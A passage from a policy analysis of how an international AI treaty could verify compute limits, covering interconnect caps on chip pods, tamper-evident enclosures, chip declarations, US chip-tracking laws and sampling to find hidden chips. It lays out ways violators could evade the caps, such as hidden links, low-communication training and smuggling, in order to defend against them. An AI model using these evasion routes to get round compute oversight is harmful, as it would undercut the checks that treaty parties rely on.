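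In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia denied that its chips have any of these features and said they never should. It objected in particular to controls that could disable a chip remotely without the user's knowledge and consent. The denial was also aimed at Washington. According to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require manufacturers to add tracking technology and would leave room for remote kill switches later.

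The accusation was damaging even without proof. A treaty would require Chinese companies to install new American firmware on chips like the H20, with the stated purpose of limiting them, and a refusal would be easy to justify within China.

A link restriction could avoid much of Nvidia's objection, because the owner would know about it, the rules would be public, and a fixed pod list would need no outside signal to keep working. But if the restriction also needs licences that expire, as Scher and Thiergart suspect, the chip would have something very close to a kill switch. Expiring licences would make the restriction harder to evade, but they are also the feature owners would resent most.

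Ansari doesn't think engineering alone can resolve the problem of trust. Remote control over chips would give a few chip-producing states, mainly the United States, power over everyone else's computing. The International Atomic Energy Agency has no such power to switch off a reactor. Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown would help, but nobody has designed such a system in detail.

Baker and colleagues describe a milder arrangement for licences that may suit pod lists better. The country under inspection would issue its own licences, using a small number of its own chips that the other side knows about. The other side would monitor all communication with those chips and see every licence, but couldn't veto any. China could set up and repair its own pods, and the United States would notice if a chip appeared on two lists. Neither country could shut down the other's data centres,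 but the United States also couldn't stop a violation it learned about.

### Owners who refuse the update

Some owners will refuse openly. Petrie's incentives (a legal duty, easier approval for future purchases and the warranty) don't all work on the same people.

Of the three options, a legal duty is the most direct, and it suits cloud companies with known addresses and a lot to lose. It does little when the government that should enforce it wants the chips to stay unrestricted. The threat of losing access to future chips is weaker if the treaty also limits production, because owners then have fewer future purchases to protect and their existing chips are worth more. The warranty is the weakest option for a treaty because it expires while the chip still works.

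Chip makers also need a reason to write the update. Petrie suggests that governments could let them sell to customers that export controls would otherwise rule out. He also wants outside researchers to review and attack the design, because a maker has an interest in keeping it cheap and unobtrusive. For the same reason, he would not let makers decide who gets a licence.

Open refusal of the update is easier to handle than cheating, because inspectors know which declared chips have sent no report. They can count all those chips as unrestricted when they estimate how large a forbidden cluster the country could build. A treaty should make this the default, so that an owner gains nothing by claiming that the update failed.

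### Assurance against a company, a smuggler and a state

Ansari divides adversaries into companies, well-resourced non-state groups, and states. The table uses these categories but separates cases where the same kind of adversary would face very different tasks. The ratings are judgements, since no one has tested a firmware link restriction.

| Adversary | Most likely way round | Assurance from firmware alone | What would raise it |
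|---|---|---|---|
| Company whose government enforces the treaty | Delaying the update, or using a known flaw | Good for H100s and later Nvidia chips, weak for A100s | A legal duty and prompt fixes |
| Smuggler with chips that already have the update | Hardware attacks on a few chips at a time, or an unfixed flaw | Moderate | Licences that expire |
| Smuggler with chips that never got it | None needed | None | Finding the chips |
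| State using foreign-made chips | Hardware attacks on a large scale, or a flaw it keeps secret | Low | Inspections, and seals on servers |
| State using chips that its own companies make | A hidden weakness in the approved firmware, or false keys | Very low | Published source code, shared control of signing, and limits outside the chip |

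## Restricting the links from outside the chip

If the limit is built into the cables and switches around a chip, inspectors need to trust only network equipment that both sides can take apart, not the chip's own reports. The simplest version slows the connections between groups of chips. A more ambitious version seals the chips in an enclosure with a small processor that controls what data leaves it.

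### Pods with a slow exit

Scher and Thiergart described the simple version in 2024. An operator keeps full-speed links among 128 H100s, which is 16 ordinary servers, and connects this pod to everything else through a device with a physical switch. The switch sets the device to carry either about 400 gigabits per second or about 1 megabit per second, which is far less than an ordinary home connection. The pod normally uses the slower setting.

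Inspectors visit at random, and cameras watch the equipment between visits. Someone also has to track the approved cables and devices from the factory, so that the operator can't install faster ones that look the same. These measures don't give inspectors access to the operator's code, data or models, so they should be easier for a government to accept than checks on what the chips compute.

Scher and Thiergart rated the idea highly feasible and thought engineers would need less than two years. Unplugging cables would work in the meantime. They preferred new equipment that changes speed in a way inspectors can verify, and expected it to need only small modifications to existing technology.

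### The calculation for Llama 3.1 405B

In ordinary training, a pod sends out Llama's 405 billion gradients after every step and receives as many back. At 16 bits each, that is about 810 gigabytes each way. Scher and Thiergart calculated that each step of Meta's run took 6.2 seconds, so the pod needs:

810 GB ÷ 6.2 s ≈ 131 GB/s in each direction

Text takes up far less room. Llama reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and 17 bits are enough to pick out any one of the 128,000 in its vocabulary. In Meta's tests, 16 H100s read about 5,000 tokens of input per second, so a pod of 128 would read about 40,000:

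40,000 tokens/s × 17 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 85 KB/s

The chips write replies more slowly, at about a fifth of that rate, so outgoing text needs only 17 KB/s.

A violator would use a training method that needs less communication. Scher and Thiergart took into account pods that work alone for 100 steps before they synchronise and that compress each update a hundredfold. Together these cut the traffic by a factor of 10,000, to 8.1 gigabytes every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s. They then chose a limit of 125 KB/s, or 1 megabit per second (Mb/s), which would make even this training run about 100 times slower but is still above the 85 KB/s that text needs.

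| Limit on each pod | Time to send one compressed update | Slowdown of the low-communication run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Mb/s (Scher and Thiergart) | 18 hours | About 105 times |
| 10 Mb/s | 1.8 hours | About 10 times |
| 100 Mb/s | 11 minutes | Almost none |
| 1 Gb/s | 65 seconds | None |
| 8 Gb/s (the US Bureau of Industry and Security's figure of 1 gigabyte per second) | 8 seconds | None |

On these assumptions, a run that should take 100 days would take almost 29 years at 1 Mb/s and about three years at 10 Mb/s. A limit of 100 Mb/s or more would stop only ordinary training. MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would count chips as networked when the bandwidth between servers exceeds 25 gigabits per second. That threshold helps determine which chips form a cluster that a government must declare. If it were used as an interconnect cap, it would allow 25,000 times the pod limit.

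A training run can also be divided by pipeline parallelism instead of data parallelism. Each pod then holds some of the model's layers and passes its intermediate results for every token to the next pod. Scher and Thiergart imagined an operator who claims that 128 pods are answering users but uses them to train one very deep model this way. If each token needs 5,000 numbers of 16 bits, a 1 Mb/s link carries 12.5 tokens per second. Compressing the results a hundredfold would raise that to 1,250, about 1/2,000 of the rate in Llama's training run. They warned that if a model's intermediate results are mostly zeros, they could be compressed much further.

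### The high-speed window

Loading Llama into a pod at 1 Mb/s would take about 75 days, assuming two bytes per parameter. Scher and Thiergart therefore proposed a short period at full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours, and left the details to future work.

Those details matter because a window long enough to load Llama carries at least 810 gigabytes, about 37 times the 21.6 gigabytes that the slow link carries in 48 hours. A violator could use the window to synchronise the pods without compressing anything. There would be only 50 such windows in 100 days, which is probably too few for good training, but the window would still be the fastest route out of the pod.

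The treaty could let data enter but not leave during a window. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* mentions data diodes, devices that pass data in one direction, as a way to deliver licences to chips. The same devices could let a model in while restricting updates to the slow link.

The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* lists another measure that would fit here, periodically erasing clusters to delete any hidden training progress. If inspectors erased a pod at each window and the operator then reloaded an approved model, the pod would lose any hidden progress except what it had already sent out, which could be up to 21.6 gigabytes. That is enough for two or three compressed updates, so erasing would make cheating harder but not impossible.

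### Newer chips and sparse models

The 1 Mb/s limit comes from a model released in 2024 and a pod of H100s. To see how it holds up for later models, it helps to write the gradient traffic in a general form. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, and each parameter produces a two-byte gradient, so the number of parameters cancels out:

bytes per second ≈ 2 × pod speed ÷ (6 × tokens per step)

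Here pod speed is the operations per second the pod actually achieves. For 128 H100s at 40% of their rated speed, and the 131,072 tokens that each Llama pod processed per step, the formula gives 130 GB/s, almost exactly Scher and Thiergart's figure. A model with ten times as many parameters would need the same bandwidth, because each step would produce ten times as many gradients but also take ten times as long. The same pod would read and write text more slowly with the larger model, so larger models of this type widen the margin.

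Faster chips increase both kinds of traffic. A pod of 128 B200s has about 2.5 times the computing power of the H100 pod and would need about 210 KB/s for text, which is more than the limit allows. A treaty should therefore set the pod size in H100-equivalents or scale the limit with the pod's speed.

Sparse models are harder to accommodate. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, so it needs about an eleventh as much arithmetic per token as Llama. If the speed of reading text depended only on the amount of arithmetic, a pod running DeepSeek V3 would need about 930 KB/s, seven times the limit. The estimate is rough because real speeds also depend on memory and software.

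Gradient traffic would also grow, to about 2.4 terabytes per second, so it would still be more than two million times the text traffic. But the same limit has to apply to every model, and a violator can choose which model to train. If the parties raised the limit to 10 Mb/s so that sparse models could serve users at full speed, a low-communication training run of a model like Llama would be only ten times slower.

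Compressing the text would be safer than raising the limit. Scher and Thiergart think text would probably shrink to less than one bit per token, compared with the 17 bits used in their calculation. At one bit per token, DeepSeek V3 would need about 55 KB/s, and Llama only 5 KB/s. The parties could also set a tighter limit for outgoing data. A pod that mostly reads long documents and writes short replies could manage with 17 KB/s of outgoing data. At that rate, one compressed update would take five and a half days to leave the pod.

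Limiting the links out of a pod does not affect what the pod can train alone. Working at 40% of its rated speed, a pod of 128 H100s would need about 310 years to repeat the Grok 4 run, but it could perform 10²⁴ operations in less than eight months. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), that is the threshold above which MIRI's draft treaty would ban pre-training. A treaty with a threshold this low would need smaller pods or some check on what each pod is doing.

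### Training methods that need little communication

The main threat to the cap is DiLoCo, a training method in which each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then shares only the total change. Scher and Thiergart based their first hundredfold cut in communication on early tests of DiLoCo. With 500 steps between updates, it matched ordinary training on a 150-million-parameter model. On a 1.1-billion-parameter model, it did slightly worse with 125 steps and worse still with 500. Their compression figure came from a separate method, CocktailSGD, which shrank updates 117-fold when its developers were fine-tuning a trained model. Scher and Thiergart multiplied the two gains and called the result imprecise.

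Later methods have made the technique more practical. Streaming DiLoCo, described in February 2025 by the AI research newsletter Import AI (2025), sends different parts of the model at different times and keeps computing while it sends. Tests on models of around a billion parameters showed no loss of quality when each number of an update was stored in 4 bits. That is a fourfold reduction from the 16 bits in the Llama calculation, far short of a hundredfold.

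The largest test of these methods used DiLoCoX, which a later issue of Import AI covered. Its developers partly trained a model of 107 billion parameters on 20 servers, each with eight A800s, and limited the links between servers to 1 gigabit per second. The model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next token, was 4.20, against 3.90 for ordinary training. This means that the model gave the right token about a quarter less probability on average, a difference the developers called negligible.

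They also compared several methods on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. CocktailSGD did worst, with a loss of 5.79 against 4.06 for ordinary training. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, but it still suggests that Scher and Thiergart were generous to the violator when they assumed hundredfold compression.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (April 2026) describes a method in which groups of chips train independently, without keeping in step, and a central synchroniser combines their work. It reports results comparable to ordinary training at several scales, for both sparse and dense models, even when hardware kept failing. Scher and Thiergart had assumed a similar arrangement for their violator, with an unmonitored server outside the data centre holding the master copy. If groups no longer have to wait for each other, irregular or unreliable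 links do less to hinder a hidden run.

In May 2026 *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* estimated that methods of this kind could in theory work over links thousands of times slower than those in data centres. A reduction of that size would defeat most of the limits in the table, but would not by itself defeat the 1 Mb/s limit, which is 400,000 times slower than a 400-gigabit link.

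A violator facing the 1 Mb/s limit could also have the pods train independently for longer between updates. To keep its chips busy while sending an 8.1-gigabyte update, each pod would have to train for about 10,500 steps, but the studies that Scher and Thiergart reviewed tested no more than 500. The example violation would also involve more than 1,100 pods, compared with the 20 servers in the DiLoCoX test. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) found it unclear how far such methods can keep up with the largest conventional training runs.

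The parties could respond to better methods by lowering the limit, but only until it began to slow ordinary text. If operators compress text to one bit per token, Llama needs 5 KB/s, so the limit could fall about 25-fold before it slowed Llama's text. Sparse models would leave much less room to lower it.

Two assessments of the cap in practice disagree. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes a complete prototype on AI chips, which the researchers tested with permitted work and attempts to cheat. They concluded that the mechanism is straightforward to set up and withstands basic subversion, including DiLoCo. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* concludes that current prototypes that try to confirm chips are only serving users are probably ineffective. Its author spent about a week on the question.

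MIRI's test is better evidence of how the equipment behaves, but a government would try more than basic subversion. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that no published analysis had yet quantified which link speeds would prevent leading training runs while allowing legitimate large-scale computing.

### Enclosures with an added processor

The other retrofit enforces the limit with a sealed box around the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes one such design, called FlexHEG. One or more accelerators sit in an enclosure that detects tampering, alongside a guarantee processor, a small chip with a published design that monitors all data entering and leaving. If someone breaks in, the device wipes its secret keys and can also destroy the accelerator.

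The guarantee processor could enforce many rules, and an interconnect cap is one of the simpler ones. *Technical Options* sets out how a group of sealed devices would form a cluster:

1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which.
2. Each guarantee processor asks an outside body for approval. The body returns the permitted partners' public keys, which anyone can use to lock a message that only the partner can open. It can also set limits on speed or time.
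3. Each processor creates a random key, encrypts its outgoing data with it, and sends that key only to the approved partners.

A device outside the group couldn't read the data it received, so an extra cable would be useless to a violator, whereas one defeats the limit in Scher and Thiergart's pods.

The processor has to sit where the data passes. It would be easy to plug into a spare PCIe slot, where it could read the accelerator's memory, but a skilled attacker might feed it false readings, and it couldn't block traffic on another route. *Technical Options* favors modifying or replacing the network adapter, which already carries the traffic between servers. Modern adapters have programmable processors and encryption circuits that handle up to 800 gigabits per second, and Amazon already fits its own adapters to Nvidia racks. But large cloud companies have built their networks around such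 adapters, and replacing them would be expensive.

An adapter can't control data that leaves by another route, such as a network port on the main processor, so the enclosure would have to surround the whole server and leave the guarded adapter as the only exit. Guarding the links inside a server would be harder. Baker and colleagues make this point about network taps, which record a sample of the traffic between chips so that inspectors can compare it with the work the operator declared. A tap that covered every link would need redesigned hardware next to the chips, because the existing hardware is proprietary or shares a package with them.

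Both sides would also have to trust the new device. Baker and colleagues suggest using one simple, open design, having both sides watch the devices being made, and letting each side scan them and take a random sample apart. This is difficult, but much easier than doing the same for an entire accelerator.

### Eight-chip servers and newer racks

Rack-scale systems suit pods better than older servers do. The 16 servers in an H100 pod need their own fast network, and inspectors have to trace every fast cable from those servers to confirm that it ends at the pod's own switch.

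Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell system, the NVL72, usually fills one rack and sometimes two, and uses NVLink for its fast internal traffic. If the treaty treated each NVL72 as one pod, the operator could remove the adapters for the fast network between racks, and an inspector would only have to confirm that they were gone. Two slower networks would remain, one for storage and the internet and one for managing the machines, and both would need a limit. The system is equivalent to about 180 H100s, which makes it larger than Scher and Thiergart's pod. It would need about 120 KB/s for text when running Llama, just within their limit.

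The comparison is less clear for sealed enclosures:

| | Eight-chip H100 server | 72-chip Blackwell rack |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Usually fans, so the enclosure needs openings for air | Liquid, so pipes have to pass through the wall or exchange heat at it |
| Failures per year at the rate in Meta's Llama run | About 1 | About 8 |
| Enclosures to break open for the example violation | About 18,000 | About 800 |

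*Technical Options* suggests covering air openings with metal foam that leaves no straight path for a tool. For racks, it suggests sealing in more chips than the operator needs, so the system keeps working after a few fail. This would work for an NVL72, where each chip connects to central switches, but would be harder for Google's TPUs, which connect in a grid and depend on their neighbours to pass data along. Rack enclosures would be quicker to design because racks follow standard dimensions, but breaking into one gives a violator nine times as many chips.

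### Cost and timing

Neither retrofit has a published price, but *Technical Options* guesses that operators would tolerate extra costs of 1–2% in normal conditions, 5% to satisfy regulations, and 20% if senior leaders strongly supported the scheme. For the 4 million Hopper chips that Nvidia sold for about $100 billion, 5% would be $5 billion. The paper also proposes a research programme of $10 million to $100 million to produce a working FlexHEG. Much of that work concerns checks on what the chips compute, which a link restriction doesn't need. The paper estimates that the enclosure and the processor design alone would take 14 to 54 person-years.

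The number of devices needed depends on where the limit is applied. Dividing the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 into pods of 128 would require about 125,000 slow links out of the pods, one per pod. Putting one guarded adapter on every eight H100-equivalents would require 2 million adapters. Baker and colleagues likewise expect that monitoring every chip closely could require millions of devices.

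Scher and Thiergart estimate a lead time of one to three years for adding a secure processor and enclosure to existing chips or servers. *Technical Options* gives the same range for an enclosure that shows tampering, and estimates two to four years for deployment if integration goes smoothly. The only FlexHEG prototype it mentions measures power use and doesn't restrict links. Pods are therefore the better choice for a treaty that has to start soon, and enclosures could replace some of the inspections later.

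### How the limit fails and how it shows

Inspectors would be able to see some violations much more easily than others.

| Way round the limit | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Extra cable between pods | A port or cable that isn't on the site plan |
| Hidden radio link | Radio signals near the pod, or a gap in its shielding |
| Disks carried between pods | Camera footage of people and storage devices |
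| Fast cable in an approved casing | A speed test on a random sample |
| Updates sent during the high-speed window | Outgoing data, or a different model at every loading |
| Updates disguised as text on the slow link | A link running at its limit all day, or replies that inspectors can't reproduce from the declared model |
| Legal pods that generate training text | Nothing in the network equipment, since the pods are within the limit |

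The simplest violation is a hidden connection. A 500 Mb/s link, about the speed of a 5G phone, is almost five times as fast as Scher and Thiergart's low-communication run requires, which is why they suggested enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio waves. But every pod in the run would need its own link, so a violator combining 145,000 H100s would have to hide more than 1,100 links. If inspectors opened one pod in every 100 and recognised a hidden link only one time in ten, they would have a 68% chance of finding at least one.

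Images and video pose a different problem, because the limit gets in the way of legitimate users. At 125 KB/s, a pod could send out a one-megabyte picture every eight seconds, which is very little for 128 H100s. Scher and Thiergart were unsure how to solve this and suggested keeping most pods to text while a few handled larger files under closer supervision. MIRI's researchers found with their prototype that generating images and video takes less communication than training, so there is room for a limit between the two, though it might have to be higher than 1 Mb/s.

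Requests for exemptions would be the first sign of this failure. A treaty should grant few exemptions, because a pod allowed 100 Mb/s for video could take part in a low-communication training run at almost full speed.

The last way the restriction can fail is that a government openly leaves the treaty, sends the inspectors home and reconnects the fast cables, which restores its large clusters. Scher and Thiergart compare this to the United States leaving the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The other parties would know at once, but they would have only as long to respond as the rewiring and the training run take, perhaps a little over 100 days for a run the size of Grok 4.

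Removing the fast switches from the country or destroying them would lengthen the warning time. MIRI's draft treaty already counts networking equipment as AI hardware. Enclosures that destroy the chips when someone opens them would add delay, because the government would first have to find a way past the seals. Scher and Thiergart doubt that any such measure could survive years of open defiance, since a determined state could eventually build unrestricted chips of its own.

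## Declaring existing chips and finding the ones left out

Slow exits and sealed enclosures limit only the chips that inspectors know about. A treaty would therefore start with a baseline declaration, in which each party lists the AI chips it holds. Inspectors can confirm fairly easily that a listed chip is where it should be, but finding a chip a government left off the list is much harder.

### What the list should contain

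The parties first need to agree on a reference date and a production cut-off. On the reference date, each party would count every accelerator in its territory, including chips in warehouses, repair shops and lorries. After the production cut-off, nobody would be allowed to make accelerators without a link restriction. Chips made between the two dates would also be legacy chips, so factories would have to report their output until the cut-off.

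The stock of chips would keep growing while parties wrote their lists. The world added about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025. At that pace, it would add more than 4 million in 120 days, about 30 times the 145,000 H100s in the example violation. Inspectors should therefore be at the factories before the counting starts.

| Entry | Contents | Use in an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact model and its H100-equivalents | Adding up each party's total |
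| Identity | The maker's serial number and, if the chip has a built-in key, the public half of it | Matching the chip with the maker's records |
| Owner and operator | The company that owns the chip and the company that runs it | Following resales |
| Site | Building, room and rack | Visiting the chip |
| Links | The chips it shares fast links with, and the network equipment around them | Comparing each pod with the interconnect cap |
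| Retrofit status | None, firmware (with its version) or an outside limit | Counting the chips that could join a forbidden cluster |
| History | Date made, seller, imports and repairs | Comparing the entry with sales and customs records |

Legacy chips need their own category because a missing one can join any cluster, whereas a missing restricted chip still has only slow links to chips outside its pod. The category is also easier to police because nobody may make legacy chips after the cut-off. The list can therefore only shrink, and an owner caught with an unlisted legacy chip can't claim it was delivered recently.

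A retrofitted chip should stay in the category, because its owner might later find a way to undo the retrofit. If the list records each chip's firmware version, inspectors can find every affected chip when someone discovers a flaw in one version.

The list of declared chips has to be updated when operators replace broken ones. At the failure rate in Meta's Llama training run, 10 million accelerators would have about 3,000 failures a day. If one failure in ten required a new chip, operators would replace 300 a day, and they couldn't wait for an inspector each time. They could keep declared spares on site, swap one in immediately and report it the same day. The broken chip should stay on the list until inspectors confirm it has been destroyed. Otherwise an owner could report working chips as broken and take them elsewhere.

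When a chip is sold, the seller and the buyer should both report the sale, and the seller should remain responsible for the chip until the buyer's report arrives. This gives the seller a reason to find out who the buyer is.

### MIRI's draft treaty

The most detailed public model is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an annotated version of MIRI's proposal on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Article V would require each party to give a new international agency a register of its AI chips within 120 days of the treaty taking effect and to update it every 90 days. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity and links, with serial numbers "where available". It would not have to name owners or record retrofits, both of which a treaty built on an interconnect cap would need.

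Article V covers any set of chips totaling more than 16 H100-equivalents if the chips are in one place, work on the same tasks, or have more than 25 gigabits per second of bandwidth between their servers. One 72-chip Blackwell rack would be covered. So would three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building, but not two, because they total exactly 16.

Parties would gather all covered chips in declared facilities. Owners would keep title to their chips, and large data centres would stay where they are. Small clusters might have to move into a larger site, where their owners could use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. A party would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and the agency could send someone to watch. Broken chips would count as working until the agency certified that they had been destroyed.

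The 16-chip threshold comes from how long a small cluster would need to train something dangerous. If Anyone Builds It's commentary assumes 8-bit arithmetic at half the rated speed. On that basis, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations, the level at which the draft requires a report, and two years to reach its ban at 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, so few private individuals would cross the line. The commentary also gives a practical reason for not going lower:

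| Chips in a data centre | How hard it is to find, according to the commentary |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy |
| 10,000 | Probably also fairly easy |
| 1,000 | Unclear |
| Fewer than 100 | Possibly quite difficult |

The drafters expect 16 to be hard to enforce, but they would let the agency lower it to 8 if necessary.

The two-year figure assumes that each small owner works alone. Fifty owners with 16 H100s each could reach 10²⁴ operations in about two weeks if their chips worked together without losses. The draft would treat those chips as one covered cluster, but nobody would have a list of the owners, because the draft does not register smaller holdings. It only calls for governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor chip sales. The reason given in the commentary is that few such chips should be left over once parties have listed the clusters.

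That expectation may be right, but nobody has tested it. Little is known about the owners of between 4 and 5 million H100-equivalents. Still, a violator who wanted 145,000 H100s from owners with 16 or fewer each would have to buy from more than 9,000 owners, and dealers would probably notice.

The commentary also considers a staged count, in which parties would declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days and sites above 10,000 within the next 30 days. This would give intelligence agencies time to expand their search for smaller sites, but it would also give governments time to hide chips. For an interconnect cap, the large sites matter most at the start because they could hold a forbidden cluster without any rewiring between buildings.

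Once the chips are in declared facilities, *Article VII* of If Anyone Builds It would let the agency check how they are used. The agency could station inspectors, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work on its own machines. It could also require retrofitted mechanisms and limit the bandwidth between chips. If these measures did not give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off.

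According to the commentary, hardware controls might eventually replace this arrangement. It includes a CNAS team estimate that producing enough new, securely monitored chips might take four years, the same figure Ansari cites. It also suggests that retrofitting old chips could take one to two years if parties were already tracking them. A declaration would therefore be worth making even if every party planned to rely on retrofits later.

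Governments would have strong reasons to resist declaring all their chips. A full list would show rivals where a country keeps its military accelerators and how many chips each of its companies owns. The commentary also notes that gathering chips together would make them easier to destroy if a party kept violating the treaty. The draft lets the agency treat clusters differently according to how sensitive they are for national security, but does not explain how.

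As a remedy, each party could hand over its list in encrypted form and unlock only the entries inspectors ask for. It couldn't change the other entries afterwards, and the inspectors would learn little about sites they never visited. The parties would still have to publish their totals, since the inspectors need those to judge whether a gap matters.

### Laws that reach chips already sold

In 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* proposed an international registry to which chip makers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer. Such a registry works best for chips it has tracked from the factory, and it would need a baseline declaration to cover older ones.

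The US Chip Security Act would allow something similar for exported chips. A House committee approved the bill 42–0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). In June 2026, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed adding a version to the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported, citing unnamed sources, that congressional leaders had agreed by early December 2026 to include the Act. The leaders had not yet released the final text, and the defence bill still had to pass.

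Huizenga's version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for every covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. A location signal would qualify, but so would a periodic audit or a statement from a trusted American company. A chip that reached Malaysia in 2024 and stayed with the same owner would not need a mechanism. The department could still check that chip's location and owner, and could keep a record of where every exported chip is and who uses it.

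The text has two gaps that matter for a treaty. It does not direct the department to apply any rule to chips inside the United States, which leaves out a large part of the world's stock. It also does not direct the department to require anything that may hinder what a chip can do, such as a kill switch, and this probably excludes link restrictions too.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects to two other features. Audits need only be periodic, so an owner who can predict the date has time to move chips. The record of exported chips is also optional, although it could be very useful for verifying a treaty later. Rehman claims no legal experience and read the March committee version, but Huizenga's June text has the same wording on both points.

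It is also unclear how much of the tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report. Nvidia never put this in writing. Foster plans a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, with a check before the chip could connect.

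On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out accelerators) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Nvidia has given no start date. The software already monitors more than 100,000 chips, probably less than 1% of the world's stock. It runs on the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but cryptographically verifies a chip's identity only on the last two, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

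Location signals are also imprecise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to show that a chip has moved from Singapore to Shanghai, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in, so inspectors would still have to visit.

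One American rule already applies to chips installed in foreign data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security put it into force on 19 November 2026 to stop Chinese companies from renting accelerators abroad that they cannot import. A data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if it uses covered chips to give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, computing power above a performance score of 12 million, equivalent to about 750 H100s. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already on site can become subject to the rule if their use changes. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026).

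The rule covers customers rather than clusters, so a data centre that serves only European companies does not need to report its chips. The rule is useful for a treaty because operators now have to keep customer records. Malaysia may soon supply records of the chips themselves. Its trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their accelerator imports and power use, according to *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) in The Vanguard USA, a minor outlet.

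### Checking the list against outside records

An inspector can use a party's own list only to confirm that the listed chips exist. To find chips left off the list, the inspector has to start from records the party did not write, preferably the chip maker's.

Suppose Nvidia hands over the serial numbers of every accelerator it has sold, and inspectors pick some at random and ask to see each chip. If China held 1.8 million H100-equivalents and had hidden 145,000 of them, a random sample of 50 would have a 98% chance of including at least one hidden chip. The five large American companies hold about 14 million, so the same number of hidden chips would be 1% of their stock, and inspectors would need a sample of about 300 for a 96% chance. These figures treat every chip as one H100-equivalent and assume that the sales records are complete.

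The sample is small enough to be practical, even for a large country. The inspectors should choose the serial numbers themselves and stop all movement of chips during the inspection. Otherwise an owner could move the same server between sites and present it twice. If a chip can sign a report, the inspectors can check its key as well as its label. For an A100, they would probably have only the label and any marks they had made earlier.

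Sales records rarely show where a chip is now. Nvidia knows its first customer, but chips then pass through server assemblers, dealers and cloud companies. If someone smuggled a chip from Singapore to China, inspectors would find it missing in Singapore but would have no proof that China had it. Each missing chip therefore has to count against the last party that declared or bought it, or nobody will have a reason to find it.

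Export licences can mislead as well. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), American records released in November showed that the Commerce Department had approved the export of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May 2026, but none had shipped by then. An inspector who compared a Chinese declaration with those approvals would have been looking for chips that had never entered the country. Shipping and customs records are a better guide, although Malaysia's and China's figures for the server trade between them have differed by billions of dollars.

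The state that holds the records may also be slow to act on them. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, the Singapore company with the missing Nvidia servers. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until November 2026. A spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Delays like this are possible, so an international agency should get the raw sales records instead of waiting for each government to pass on its conclusions.

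China's own chips are the weakest part of this check because Huawei would supply the list. The lowest and highest estimates of its 2025 output differ by about 400,000 H100-equivalents, nearly three times the example violation. Inspectors could check Huawei's figures against its purchases of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that accelerators need, and against packaging plants' records. Article VI of the MIRI draft provides for monitoring memory, packaging and assembly for new chips, but for chips made before the treaty, inspectors would be relying on old records that the Chinese side had time to alter.

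### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Governments could try to find forbidden clusters by looking for the buildings that house them. A data centre with 100,000 H100s needs about 140 megawatts and is hard to conceal. MIRI's researchers argue for tracking chips instead, because distributed training lets a violator use many small sites. They estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts. Twenty-nine sites of that size could share the example violation, and each would be half as large as the smallest site that intelligence agencies can probably locate, according to the commentary.

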